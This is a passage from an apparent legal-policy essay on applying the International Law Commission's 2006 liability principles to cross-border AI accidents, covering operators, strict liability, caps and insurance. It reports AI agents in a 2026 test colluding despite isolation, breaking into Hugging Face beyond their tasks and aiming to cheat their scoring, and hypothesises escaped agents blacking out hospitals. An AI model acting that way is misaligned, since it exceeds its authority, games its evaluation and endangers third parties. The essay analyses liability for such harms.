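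The Commission's weapons example, which covers an accidental explosion but not a government's use of the weapons, also helps distinguish accidents from misuse. The State B case resembles the explosion, since nobody chose to attack the hospitals. Suppose instead that a criminal uses a published model to make a pathogen and starts an outbreak abroad. The disease spreads physically, but only because the criminal decided to release it. The developer can compare this to the use of weapons in a war, but an army controls its own weapons, while anyone can obtain a published model, which makes some misuse predictable. If a pathogen instead escaped from a laboratory that AI was running, the laboratory work would meet the physical condition without any argument about software.

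| What happens abroad | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shut down a power grid and patients die | Outside | Within |
| A criminal uses a published model to start an outbreak | Outside | Doubtful, because someone else chose to cause the harm |
| Agents delete a company's records | Outside | Outside, unless the loss injures people or damages equipment |
| AI carries out a fraud or sets off a market crash | Outside | Outside |

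Deleted data is a borderline case. The Commission wrote that property includes movable and immovable property, and a court might extend this to a company's files. But calling the files property would not make their deletion a physical consequence. If the deleted files were a hospital's medication records and patients received the wrong drugs as a result, their injuries could qualify on the wide reading.

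Fraud and market losses fall outside the principles on either reading. A market crash caused by a private company's trading software has no physical consequences, so it is not covered, even though the Commission's exclusion strictly refers only to state policies. Theft, fraud and lost business may be among the most common cross-border harms from AI, and the principles would leave nearly all of them uncompensated.

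### Which state is the State of origin

AI work can take place in several States at once, which makes the State of origin hard to identify. For example, a developer in State X might run its model in a rented data centre in State Y, and a customer in State Z might give it a task that leads to damage elsewhere.

In 2001 the Commission treated territory as the main test, so when several states claim jurisdiction over an activity, the territorial claim prevails. If the activity is the computing itself, this test points to State Y. That result is odd, because the data centre's owner may only rent out machines and know nothing about the model, while the people who decide what the model may do and can shut it down are in State X. It makes more sense to describe the activity as operating an AI service, which the developer does from its offices in State X. State X is then the State of origin on ordinary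 territorial grounds. State Z qualifies only if the customer's task was dangerous in its own right.

The Commission also foresaw that more than one state might have jurisdiction, in which case each must comply with the prevention articles, individually and, when appropriate, jointly. State X could therefore supervise the developer while State Y set security rules for the data centre. The 2006 principles give less guidance on who pays, because they refer to a single State of origin and the Commission chose not to fix in advance what share of the loss each party should bear.

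The choice of State of origin can also determine whether the damage is transboundary. Suppose the agents in the rented data centre disable hospitals in State Y. If State Y is the only State of origin, the accident is domestic, and the patients have no claim under the principles against a developer based abroad. If State X is also a State of origin, the damage is transboundary.

A ship normally falls under the jurisdiction of its flag state, but AI models have no flag. States could agree to treat a developer's home state in a similar way, though the Commission's texts do not establish such a rule.

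The British test of Claude Mythos 5 raises this difficulty. An American company developed the model, and a British government institute designed the exercise and decided to allow internet access. The United Kingdom is the natural State of origin if the hazardous activity was the test, but the United States is arguably one too if the activity was supplying a model with its safeguards off. The test is the better description of the activity, because its conditions created most of the risk.

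Publishing a model's weights weakens the home state's role further. Someone in a fourth country can download the weights, alter the model and run it on a private computer, and the hazardous activity then takes place in that country. Its government may not know the model is there or be able to supervise its use. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on freely available American models. The firm's liability for bad advice is fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. One could argue that the hazardous activity was publication, which took place in the developer's country. That argument is easier to make when the danger was evident at the time and when the model caused the harm without much alteration.

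### Harm in every state at once

A failure in a widely used model, or an attack that spreads by itself, might cause damage almost everywhere on the same day. The principles exclude damage to the high seas because no state controls them, but hospitals in Kenya and Peru are each under a state's jurisdiction. The Commission accepted that more than one state may suffer damage from the same incident, and it set no limit on how many.

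Every State except the State of origin would then be an affected State. Victims in the State of origin would have to rely on its domestic law or on a share of any compensation fund. The significance threshold could cause injustice elsewhere. An incident that costs ten million people in 100 countries a few dollars each does very large damage in total, but perhaps no significant damage to any one of them.

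The Principles are also poorly suited to the worst outcomes. Tran describes catastrophic AI harms as ones that would be beyond any single state's capacity to regulate or repair. A compensation scheme works only if the company responsible still exists, courts are open and most of the world is well enough to help the rest. If AI caused a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear, all of these conditions might fail, and prevention would matter far more than allocating loss.

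### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automated system would score their work so that they could cheat it. Some of them recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and took part anyway. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the long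 records and warned that it was often unreliable.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents and had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta argues that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and is therefore a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the public shares (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

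The break-in is better evidence of risk than of loss. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, the activity would meet the Commission's objective test, under which an activity can be hazardous even if the operator missed the danger. OpenAI's reply may help California, since a properly informed observer ought to know about a problem familiar to every major lab. But the reply dates from November, and the test concerns what such an observer could have known in July. Anthropic disclosed its own first three incidents only on 30 July. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal records of earlier failures, if California can obtain them and prove its allegation.

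A claim for compensation under the principles over this incident would almost certainly fail. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of services, apparently referring to its own. Copying or viewing data has no physical consequences on either reading of the condition. It is also unclear whether any damage crossed a border, since neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a loss outside the United States or says which countries the datasets' owners are from. If one owner was a German company, the border condition might be met, but the company would still have to show significant damage to persons, property or the environment.

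The cost of investigating and securing the systems comes closest to a recoverable loss, but Principle 2 covers such costs only as a response to damage that itself falls within the principles, so this claim would probably fail as well. California's suit seeks court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, the surrender of profits and the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly. A foreign company whose data the agents had copied would still have to bring its own claim.

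## Operator liability without proof of fault

Principle 4 deals with who should pay for an accident that falls within the principles. Under its first paragraph, the State of origin should take "all necessary measures" to ensure that victims can obtain prompt and adequate compensation, though it does not necessarily have to pay them itself. The International Law Commission thought that a government that permits a hazardous activity should also make sure claims can be met, and it left the method to each government.

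The Commission would consider a court award or a negotiated lump sum "adequate" even if it covered less than the victim's full loss, as long as it was not arbitrary and grossly disproportionate to the damage.

As the first measure, paragraph 2 provides that the State should place liability on the operator "or, where appropriate, other person or entity", without requiring victims to prove fault. The State may attach conditions, limits and exceptions if they are consistent with the purposes of the principles.

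Members of the Commission disagreed about how firmly to state this. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2873rd meeting* (2006), Djamchid Momtaz noted that national laws on abnormally dangerous activities had generally adopted strict liability, and he was puzzled that Rao, the special rapporteur, had not presented it as a rule of international law. Michael Matheson warned against any wording that implied a duty. He argued that if States had a duty to ensure compensation, a State that failed to do so would itself become liable for accidents at private companies, which governments were not ready to accept. Matheson's view prevailed, and paragraph 2 remained a recommendation.

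### Who the operator is

Principle 2 defines the operator as "any person in command or control of the activity" at the time of the incident. International law has no general definition of "operator", so the Commission wrote a functional one. A court has to determine who in fact had use, control and direction of the object that caused the damage.

Command means the ability to use or control something. In the commentary's example of an aircraft, command can belong to whoever is using it at the time, or to an owner who has kept the right to navigate it. Control means the power to manage, direct or oversee. It may belong to a company that holds the permit for a plant, a contractor with the final say over the plant's technical running, or a parent company that makes the real decisions. A State can also be an operator, but an employee cannot, so a technician who opens the wrong valve and pollutes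 a foreign town's water is not personally liable as an operator.

Many liability treaties go further and place liability on one designated party, even if others contributed to the damage. Lawyers call this channelling. It helps victims because they know whom to sue without having to work out how several companies divided the work.

The treaties on nuclear accidents started the trend toward operator liability without proof of fault. The commentary cites the legal scholar L.F.E. Goldie, who wrote that these treaties channel liability to the operator "no matter how long the chain of causation, nor how novel the intervening factors", with very few exceptions. Under the 1960 Paris Convention, a public authority designates the operator of each installation, so there is little room after an accident to dispute who the operator is.

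Shipping law makes the shipowner liable for oil pollution, rather than the operator. Governments at the 1969 conference on oil pollution chose the shipowner as a compromise, when they could have made the cargo owner liable instead, or both. A company that charters a tanker may be the one operating it, but it is not liable under the 1992 version of the treaty.

Under the 1999 Basel Protocol on hazardous waste, the company that generates the waste, the exporter, the importer and the company that disposes of it can each be liable, at different stages of the waste's journey.

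The Commission concluded that primary liability belongs with the party that had the most effective control of the risk when the accident happened, or that is able to provide compensation. These may be different parties. If a small haulage firm is carrying chlorine for a large chemical company, the haulier controls the tank, but the chemical company has the money. The phrase "other person or entity" lets a State place primary liability on the chemical company.

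### Why the victim need not prove fault

The Commission's main reason for not requiring proof of fault was that the operator gains from the risk. It also thought it unfair to make victims prove negligence inside a complex operation whose workings the industry "closely guards as a secret". The case is stronger still if the defendant introduced the risk unilaterally, as when a plant's neighbours had no say in whether to accept it.

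The argument from secrecy is especially strong for AI. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who had access to the agents' records, needed AI to read them. A hospital in another country that had to prove fault would start without access to such records. The argument from unilateral risk is less clear-cut, because people in most countries use the leading models and benefit from them, but they have no say in how a developer tests its next model.

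Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law makes people who do these things pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. American courts could in principle add frontier AI to the list, but they are reluctant to extend it, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

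People often argue that strict liability also makes companies safer. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the legal standard of care pays no damages, so it saves nothing by taking more care. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever it prevents an accident. The Commission acknowledged this general assumption but warned that it may not always hold.

The Commission's larger reservation was that there is perhaps a better case for fault liability when an activity is "not dangerous" but still carries a risk of significant harm. This is hard to reconcile with the text, because a risk of significant harm is enough to bring an activity under principle 4. The most sensible reading is that strict liability suits the more dangerous activities the principles cover, and a State may keep a fault rule for the rest.

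Xue Hanqin, another member, had foreseen this difficulty. Rao's third report suggested that strict liability should apply whenever the use of something posed a risk of harm to others. Xue said this test could be "taken to extremes" until someone identified which activities were highly hazardous, but the commentary kept the wording.

An AI developer would probably argue that its work is risky but not dangerous. This is plausible for a model that answers customers' emails, but much less so for a test in which agents with their safeguards off practise breaking into computers. A State could therefore apply strict liability to such tests and fault-based liability to the email model.

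### The usual exceptions

Strict liability is not absolute, and most treaties excuse the operator in a few situations.

| Usual exception | How it might arise with AI |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict, civil war or insurrection | A missile hits a data centre and destroys the systems that contain the agents |
| An exceptional, inevitable and irresistible natural event | A solar storm of unprecedented strength disables the monitoring |
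| A compulsory order from a public authority in the injured State | The injured State's regulator orders a company to keep a faulty service running |
| A third party's intentional wrong | A saboteur releases the agents |

The operator must also have taken all appropriate measures, and the last two exceptions apply only if the order or the wrongful act was the only cause of the damage. In the treaties whose wording the commentary quotes, the operator usually has to prove the exception. A court may reduce or refuse compensation to victims who contributed to their own losses.

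The lists of exceptions vary. The 1997 treaty on nuclear damage excuses an operator for damage caused by war but not by natural disasters, and a 2005 agreement on Antarctica adds terrorism. India's Supreme Court was stricter than either in a 1987 gas leak case, holding that a company engaged in a hazardous activity could not escape liability by pleading that the damage was unforeseeable. Matheson wanted to leave the choice of exceptions to States, as long as victims still received prompt and adequate compensation.

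### Whether to cap what the operator owes

Treaties that impose strict liability often cap how much the operator must pay. The arguments for a cap are that it encourages companies to carry on with useful but dangerous work, makes the risk easier to insure, and gives the operator something in return for losing the defence that it was careful. The Commission reported that these arguments were widely accepted, though it did not regard any of them as self-evident.

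The objection to a low cap is that it can become "a licence to pollute". Suppose a company runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $4 billion of damage. Its expected damage is $4 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $2 million is worth buying. If the law caps the company's liability at $1 billion, its expected cost falls to $1 million a year, and it no longer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard. A cap can also leave innocent victims unpaid. The Commission therefore recommended high limits that reflect the size of the risk and what insurers can reasonably cover.

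The Basel Protocol and the 2003 Kiev Protocol on industrial accidents cap the operator's liability, but the Lugano Convention does not. Governments also revise caps. After the tanker Erika sank off France in 1999, they raised the shipowner's maximum liability by half. The Indian court, by contrast, held that a larger and more prosperous company must pay more.

Most schemes that cap an operator's liability lift the cap if the operator was at fault. Victims of a very large accident therefore have to prove negligence to recover losses above the limit. The Commission suggested ways to make this easier, such as requiring the operator to prove that it was careful, or obliging it by law to give victims information about its operations.

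Even without a legal cap, a company cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount, which is one reason they also want regulation.

### Causation remains the victim's burden

A victim who does not have to prove fault must still prove that the operator's activity caused the damage. The Commission called causation a "highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law". In its account, courts first asked whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act, then whether it was foreseeable, and now ask only whether they can reasonably attribute it to the defendant. The Commission left all these tests out of the principles.

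With AI, even the first step may be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Victims of a blackout would have to show whose agents entered the grid's computers, and the company that ran the agents would hold most of the evidence. Secrecy, which strict liability is supposed to overcome, therefore remains an obstacle at this stage.

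During the 2006 debate, Matheson objected to a suggestion to presume a causal link between a hazardous activity and the damage. Without some proof of a connection, he said, "all operators could be presumed liable for all damage". His objection is strong against a general presumption but weaker against a narrow one. A State could, for instance, presume causation only against a developer that had failed to keep records of what its agents did. The principles neither mention nor exclude such a rule.

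If agents from two companies were both in the network and nobody can separate the damage they did, a State can impose joint and several liability, as many legal systems do. The victim may then claim the whole amount from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves.

### Developer, deployer, cloud provider or user

The company that builds a model is often not the only one with some control over it when something goes wrong.

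| Situation | Likely operator |
|---|---|
| A developer tests agents on its own or rented computers | The developer |
| A customer sends tasks to a model that the developer runs | The developer, the customer or both |
| A power company lets a model work its switches | The power company, and perhaps the developer |
| Someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer | That person |

The second row is the hardest. The customer sets the task and may connect the model to its own systems, while the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer looks rather like the aircraft owner who has kept the right to navigate. Since the definition refers to "any person" in command or control, a court could treat both as operators.

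*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes to allocate liability by examining how the person and the model worked together and who had the authority to plan what happened. It accepts that strict liability serves victims better where no evidence of the interaction is available. Such evidence will often be unavailable after an accident abroad. Victims could instead claim from one party, which could then use whatever records exist to claim against the others.

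The liable party should usually be the developer if the accident came from the model's own behaviour. The developer knows the model best, can correct it, and is likely to have more money than most of its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for developers, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. If the danger comes mainly from the setting, as with a power grid, the case for holding the deployer liable is stronger. The power company chose to connect the model to the switches and knows what happens when they fail.

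The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states published by the Future of Life Institute, would place strict liability for catastrophes only on frontier developers. It would exempt deployers, cloud companies and users that no frontier developer controls, though they may still be liable under other laws. The bill would also void contract terms that require customers to reimburse the developer. Without this rule, a developer could be legally liable but pass the cost on to a hospital or a small software firm.

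Cloud providers are unlikely to count as operators under the Commission's definition. A provider can switch off its machines, which is a form of control, but it does not normally decide what customers run on them. Its role is closer to that of a factory's landlord than to that of the manufacturer. This would change if the provider also directed the developer's testing.

Most users are not running a hazardous activity, but a user who tells agents to attack a power grid is in command of them and could be an operator as well as a criminal. That user is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the victims, so the victims would need a claim against someone else.

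### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls how copies are used. If someone in another country runs a copy a year later and it causes an accident, that person, not the developer, was in control "at the time the incident" occurred. The Commission included these words to ensure a connection between the operator and the harm. For open models, they mean that the well-funded company that created the danger is not liable as the operator, and victims must seek compensation from someone who may be anonymous or penniless.

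Treating publication as the hazardous activity would not make the developer the operator, because publication ended before the incident. It would be better for the State to name the developer as an "other person or entity". The Basel Protocol is a precedent, since the company that generated the waste can be liable at one stage and the company that disposes of it at another.

Tsalidis's bill adopts a version of this. It makes a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the released model, or one derived from it, causes within five years. The time limit keeps the developer from facing claims indefinitely, although a five-year-old model can still do harm. The rule would clearly depart from American law, under which courts typically decline to impose strict liability on manufacturers once dangerous objects have left their control.

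### When the model or a criminal does something unexpected

The usual exceptions to liability give little help to a developer who argues that it never told its agents to attack anything and that their decision to do so broke the chain of causation. An AI model is not a person, so its conduct is not a third party's wrong, and it is hardly a natural disaster. Operators ordinarily pay for malfunctions inside the activity. Tsalidis's bill would remove any doubt by barring the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

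In its commentary, though not in principle 4 itself, the Commission suggested that a State could define strict liability to cover "all damage foreseeable in its most generalized form", regardless of knowledge of how great the danger was. Victims would then need to show only that agents trained to break into computers might foreseeably damage computers outside the test. They would not have to show that anyone expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack through a message board. The principles would still not cover every unforeseen harm, because they require the risk to have been recognisable before the accident.

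*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, whose dangers are well known and predictable. AI can act in ways nobody intended even when its developers have taken every available precaution. The paper doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, because the design defect in an AI system may be impossible to identify. That is a serious difficulty for product defect laws, but a victim suing under principle 4 would not have to identify a defect. If no amount of care can remove the danger, a fault rule leaves the remaining losses with the people harmed, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

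If a customer tricks a hosted model into helping with an attack, the developer can invoke the exception for a third party's intentional wrong, but it must show that it took all appropriate measures and that the damage resulted wholly from the criminal's act. A developer that released a model without testing it for misuse would probably fail on both points, whereas one with strong safeguards might succeed. The developer's care therefore matters again, but the developer has to prove that it was careful, instead of the victim having to prove that it was not. If hackers stole a model and the law named its developer as liable, the developer would similarly have to justify its security.

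### The case against strict liability for developers

The strongest objection is that strict liability can deter releases that would benefit society, because developers cannot charge for all the benefits. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, partly for this reason. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from releasing a model, the public would gain a further $100 million, and the expected harm is $30 million even with good safeguards. The release would make society $80 million better off. Under strict liability the company expects to lose $20 million, so it does not release the model. Under negligence a careful company owes nothing, so it does.

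Defenders of strict liability can reply that under negligence the victims still bear the $30 million, and they may live abroad and may have received none of the benefit. If the public wants the release, it can contribute to the cost through a fund or a subsidy. The Commission expected losses to be spread this way, with the State taking a share where appropriate. This is a good answer only if the State does contribute, because otherwise the company will still have a reason to hold back.

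Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would produce absurd results when people misuse or alter a model. In one example, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient suffers. He thinks hardly any court would make the original developer pay in these cases, and he is probably right. But he is criticising a general rule, and a State following the principles could adopt a much narrower one. The principles would not cover the cryptocurrency theft because it has no physical consequences. Liability for the diagnosis could stay with the university, which had control when the error occurred.

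The range of possible misuse is a harder problem because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer, unlike the maker of a driving system, cannot foresee most of what may go wrong. Insurers may therefore be unwilling to cover the risk, which supports limiting strict liability to a few severe kinds of accident.

Publishers of open models also object that many of them give their work away, so the argument that those who profit from a risk should pay for it applies less clearly to them. They also cannot recover the cost of claims from users, and strict liability might lead them to stop publishing. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that the law no longer lets charities harm people with impunity, and that generosity does not excuse donors of code from taking due care. This supports liability for negligence, but it does not show that publishers should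 pay when they have been careful. The best argument for strict liability here is that publication is hard to undo, which is persuasive mainly for models with dangerous abilities.

Under a negligence rule, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company may avoid looking for dangers because a record of what it knew could later help prove that it was careless. Strict liability reduces this incentive because the victim does not have to prove fault, but some incentive remains, since the same record might help prove causation or lift a cap on liability. Ramakrishnan expects liability of any kind to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that regulators or neutral experts must check their work.

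His own proposal would narrow the gap between the two rules. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was not careless. A victim would no longer need to understand the developer's methods before suing. But a developer that could show it had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing.

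### The claim from State B

The difference would decide the case of the State A company whose agents escaped from a test and caused a blackout in State B. Suppose State A has written principle 4 into its law and a court accepts the blackout as a physical consequence. The company ran the agents on its own servers, so it is clearly the operator. An outside audit had found that its containment met every industry standard.

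That audit might defeat the hospitals' claim under a negligence rule, but it does not affect liability under principle 4. The company also could not defend itself by showing that the agents acted on their own, or that nobody had predicted the scale of the attack, if State A has adopted the Commission's suggestion about knowledge. A hospital that ignored warnings to update its software might recover less. Each claimant would still have to prove that these particular agents caused its loss, probably using the company's own records.

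The $16 billion of lost business has no clear place in the definition of damage, which leaves $4 billion. If State A caps liability at $1 billion and divides the money in proportion to claims, a family that has lost $2 million receives $500,000. The Commission allowed "adequate" compensation to be less than full, but paying a quarter of the loss is hard to reconcile with its advice to set limits according to the size of the risk. To recover more from the company, the victims would have to show that it was negligent, and the audit would count against them. Without a cap, the company would owe the whole $4 billion, but the victims would receive it only if the company could pay.

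## Insurance, industry funds and the State's residual funding

A court may order the company in State A to pay $4 billion to the hospitals and families in State B, but a company with only $500 million cannot pay it in full. The remaining paragraphs of principle 4 deal with where the money should come from. Under paragraph 3, States should require operators to hold financial security, such as insurance, bonds or other guarantees. Paragraph 4 adds a national fund for the whole industry "in appropriate cases". If victims still cannot obtain adequate compensation, the State of origin should ensure under paragraph 5 that further money is available. Under principle 7, paragraph 2, treaties should also provide for industry or State funds to top up what the operator can pay, and an international fund may replace the national ones.

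### What "prompt and adequate" means

All this money is meant to meet the standard in paragraph 1, that compensation should be prompt and adequate. The International Law Commission used "prompt" to refer to the procedures that determine how long victims wait for a decision. The Amoco Cadiz litigation took 13 years, and the Trail Smelter dispute about 14. After the Bhopal gas disaster, lawyers litigated in India for more than five years without starting the pre-trial exchange of evidence. A hospital in State B that has to replace its computers needs money within weeks. The Commission suggested paying victims a reasonable provisional sum at once, which is much easier if someone has already set the money aside.

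An award can be "adequate" without covering the full loss, because the Commission did not intend the word to mean "sufficiency". The Bhopal claims were settled for $470 million, although India had first claimed more than $1 billion. The Commission cited this as an example of a lump-sum settlement and did not criticise the amount.

A State that breaks international law owes more than this. In the Chorzów Factory case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation for an illegal act must, as far as possible, wipe out all its consequences. The Commission noted that this standard does not apply to the lawful activities that the 2006 principles cover.

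The weaker standard causes a problem for paragraph 5, which applies only if the earlier measures are "insufficient to provide adequate compensation". If victims have received 60% of their losses, the State of origin could argue that this is adequate and add nothing. The Commission's explanation of the paragraph suggests that the State should still contribute, because it refers to ensuring that "sufficient financial resources" are available. That reading is also more sensible. A judge who awards less than a claimant asked for has assessed what the loss deserves, but nobody has made that assessment when a fund pays 60% because it is running out of money.

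### Oil spills as a model

Compensation for tanker spills shows how the layers fit together. The Commission gave the scheme's limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit the International Monetary Fund values daily from a basket of five currencies. It also noted that governments had already raised those limits with effect from November 2003. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) gives the current limits. The dollar amounts below use the rate for 7 August 2026 in the IMF's *SDR Valuation* (2026), when one SDR was worth about $1.37.

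| Layer | Who pays | Older limit, per incident | Present limit, per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner or its insurer | 59.7 million SDR ($82 million) | 89.77 million SDR ($123 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | 135 million SDR in total ($184 million) | 203 million SDR in total ($277 million) |
| Supplementary Fund, which States may choose to join | Companies that receive oil by sea | None | 750 million SDR in total ($1.02 billion) |

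The shipowner's limit is 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum. The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker is liable for up to 32.9 million SDR, or about $45 million. If a spill does $200 million of damage, the owner's insurer pays $45 million and the 1992 Fund pays the other $155 million. If the damage is $500 million, the insurer and the 1992 Fund together pay only $277 million. The Supplementary Fund pays the remaining $223 million if the country whose coast was polluted has joined it. Otherwise, claimants receive about 55% of their losses.

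Several rules make the first layer reliable. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to its owner's liability limit and carry a certificate to prove it. Insurers generally must give three months' notice before cancelling a policy early. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they do not need to pursue a shipowner whose only asset may be a sunken ship. The Commission mentioned direct claims as an option for hazardous activities generally, though the insurer could still use any defence that the operator had.

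The second and third layers take no money from the public budget. Anyone in a member State who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. By 2025 the funds had more than 120 member States, had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and had paid about $1 billion in compensation. This is a good record, but the amounts are small compared with what an AI accident might cost. The $4 billion of clearly covered loss in State B is about four times what the oil funds have paid in total.

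### Insurance for AI developers

The Commission thought that an operator's access to insurance depends mostly on how precisely it can identify the risk. This includes estimating the kinds of claims an accident would produce and the number of claims and claimants. The insurer also has to allow for losses abroad. Tanker insurers can work from the ship's tonnage, a legal limit on liability and a long record of past spills.

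AI insurers have few past claims to work from. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and said that his firm wanted to understand better how AI risks accumulate, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. With so few claims, an insurer has to guess the probability of a loss, and the price depends heavily on the guess. If State A required its AI developers to hold $1 billion of cover, and the chance of an accident that used up the whole amount were one in 3,000 a year, the expected loss would be about $333,000 a year. At one in 100, it would be $10 million. An insurer that cannot tell which estimate is closer will probably base its price on the higher one or refuse to sell.

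Insurers also worry that many customers will claim at once. Consider an insurer that sells $10 million policies to 100 companies, each with a one in 100 chance of a full claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will very rarely face more than five claims. But if all 100 companies rely on the same AI model and the only danger is that the model fails, the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally owe $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system in a factory that passes a whole run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims.

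Ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses by default, because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Lyons's article, one of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" a model that can create content such as text or code. The agents in the State B case would almost certainly fit this definition. The exclusion would then remove cover for deaths and wrecked machinery, the losses that principle 2 most clearly includes.

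Insurers do not have to use these forms, and practice varies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers still had no AI wording, which could lead to disputes over claims. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. Marsh opposes broad exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its risk business, argued that much AI risk is an existing danger in a new form, and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI's part in a loss from the other causes. Marsh has an interest in this view because it earns its money by arranging cover, but the point about causes is sound. If a power company connects a model to its switches and badly trained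 staff ignore an alarm, the resulting blackout has two causes, and an AI exclusion could leave the victims' claim in dispute for years.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Developers need much larger policies, which are hard to obtain. Insurance Journal (2025) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure significantly lower. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". Even $300 million would be less than a third of the $1 billion that State A requires in the example.

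In its October 2026 filing for a planned public share offering, Anthropic disclosed that its insurance might not be sufficient for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that insurers might lack the capacity to cover such an incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings because investors may sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But it is consistent with what Aon's Kalinich had said a year earlier.

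Insurance is only one way to meet paragraph 3. A developer could also buy a bond, obtain a bank guarantee or put its own money in a separate account. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive does not spread the loss to anyone else, so it protects victims only if the developer has put enough money into it and other creditors cannot take that money.

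State A also has to decide whether to stop a developer from operating if it can't find $1 billion of security in any form. A lack of insurance doesn't necessarily mean that an activity is too dangerous to allow, because insurers also refuse risks that are merely new or too large for their reserves. The Commission advised States to consider how much capital is available when they set minimum amounts, and it accepted that they would need some flexibility. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to require full security for the most dangerous work, such as testing agents with their safeguards off, and a smaller amount for ordinary services.

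### What a developer could pay itself

If State A does not cap the company's liability, the company's own assets are the next source of compensation after its insurance. A developer with large revenues may still have little money to spare. Suppose the company takes in $40 billion a year but spends slightly more, mostly on computing.

A $4 billion bill would be a tenth of the company's yearly revenue, and the $20 billion total loss would be half. The company could probably pay the $4 billion over time, especially if investors kept providing money. But the payment would have to come from reserves, borrowing or new investment, because the company's sales do not cover its running costs. It would also be asking investors for money just after its product had blacked out a country, when they might be least willing to provide it.

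Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how a developer can draw on several sources of money. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact notes that the company was reportedly paying part of it itself, although it is unclear how much. The settlement was for past conduct, and Anthropic could plan for it while its business continued. A disaster, however, might bring new claims every week and end the revenue needed to pay them.

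Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties for their losses without limit. If a developer that had made such promises became insolvent, those parties and its suppliers might compete with the hospitals in State B for its remaining money. This is a strong reason to require financial security before an accident, even from a company that looks rich. The requirement matters more for smaller developers, which may have neither large revenues nor generous investors.

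### An industry fund with few members

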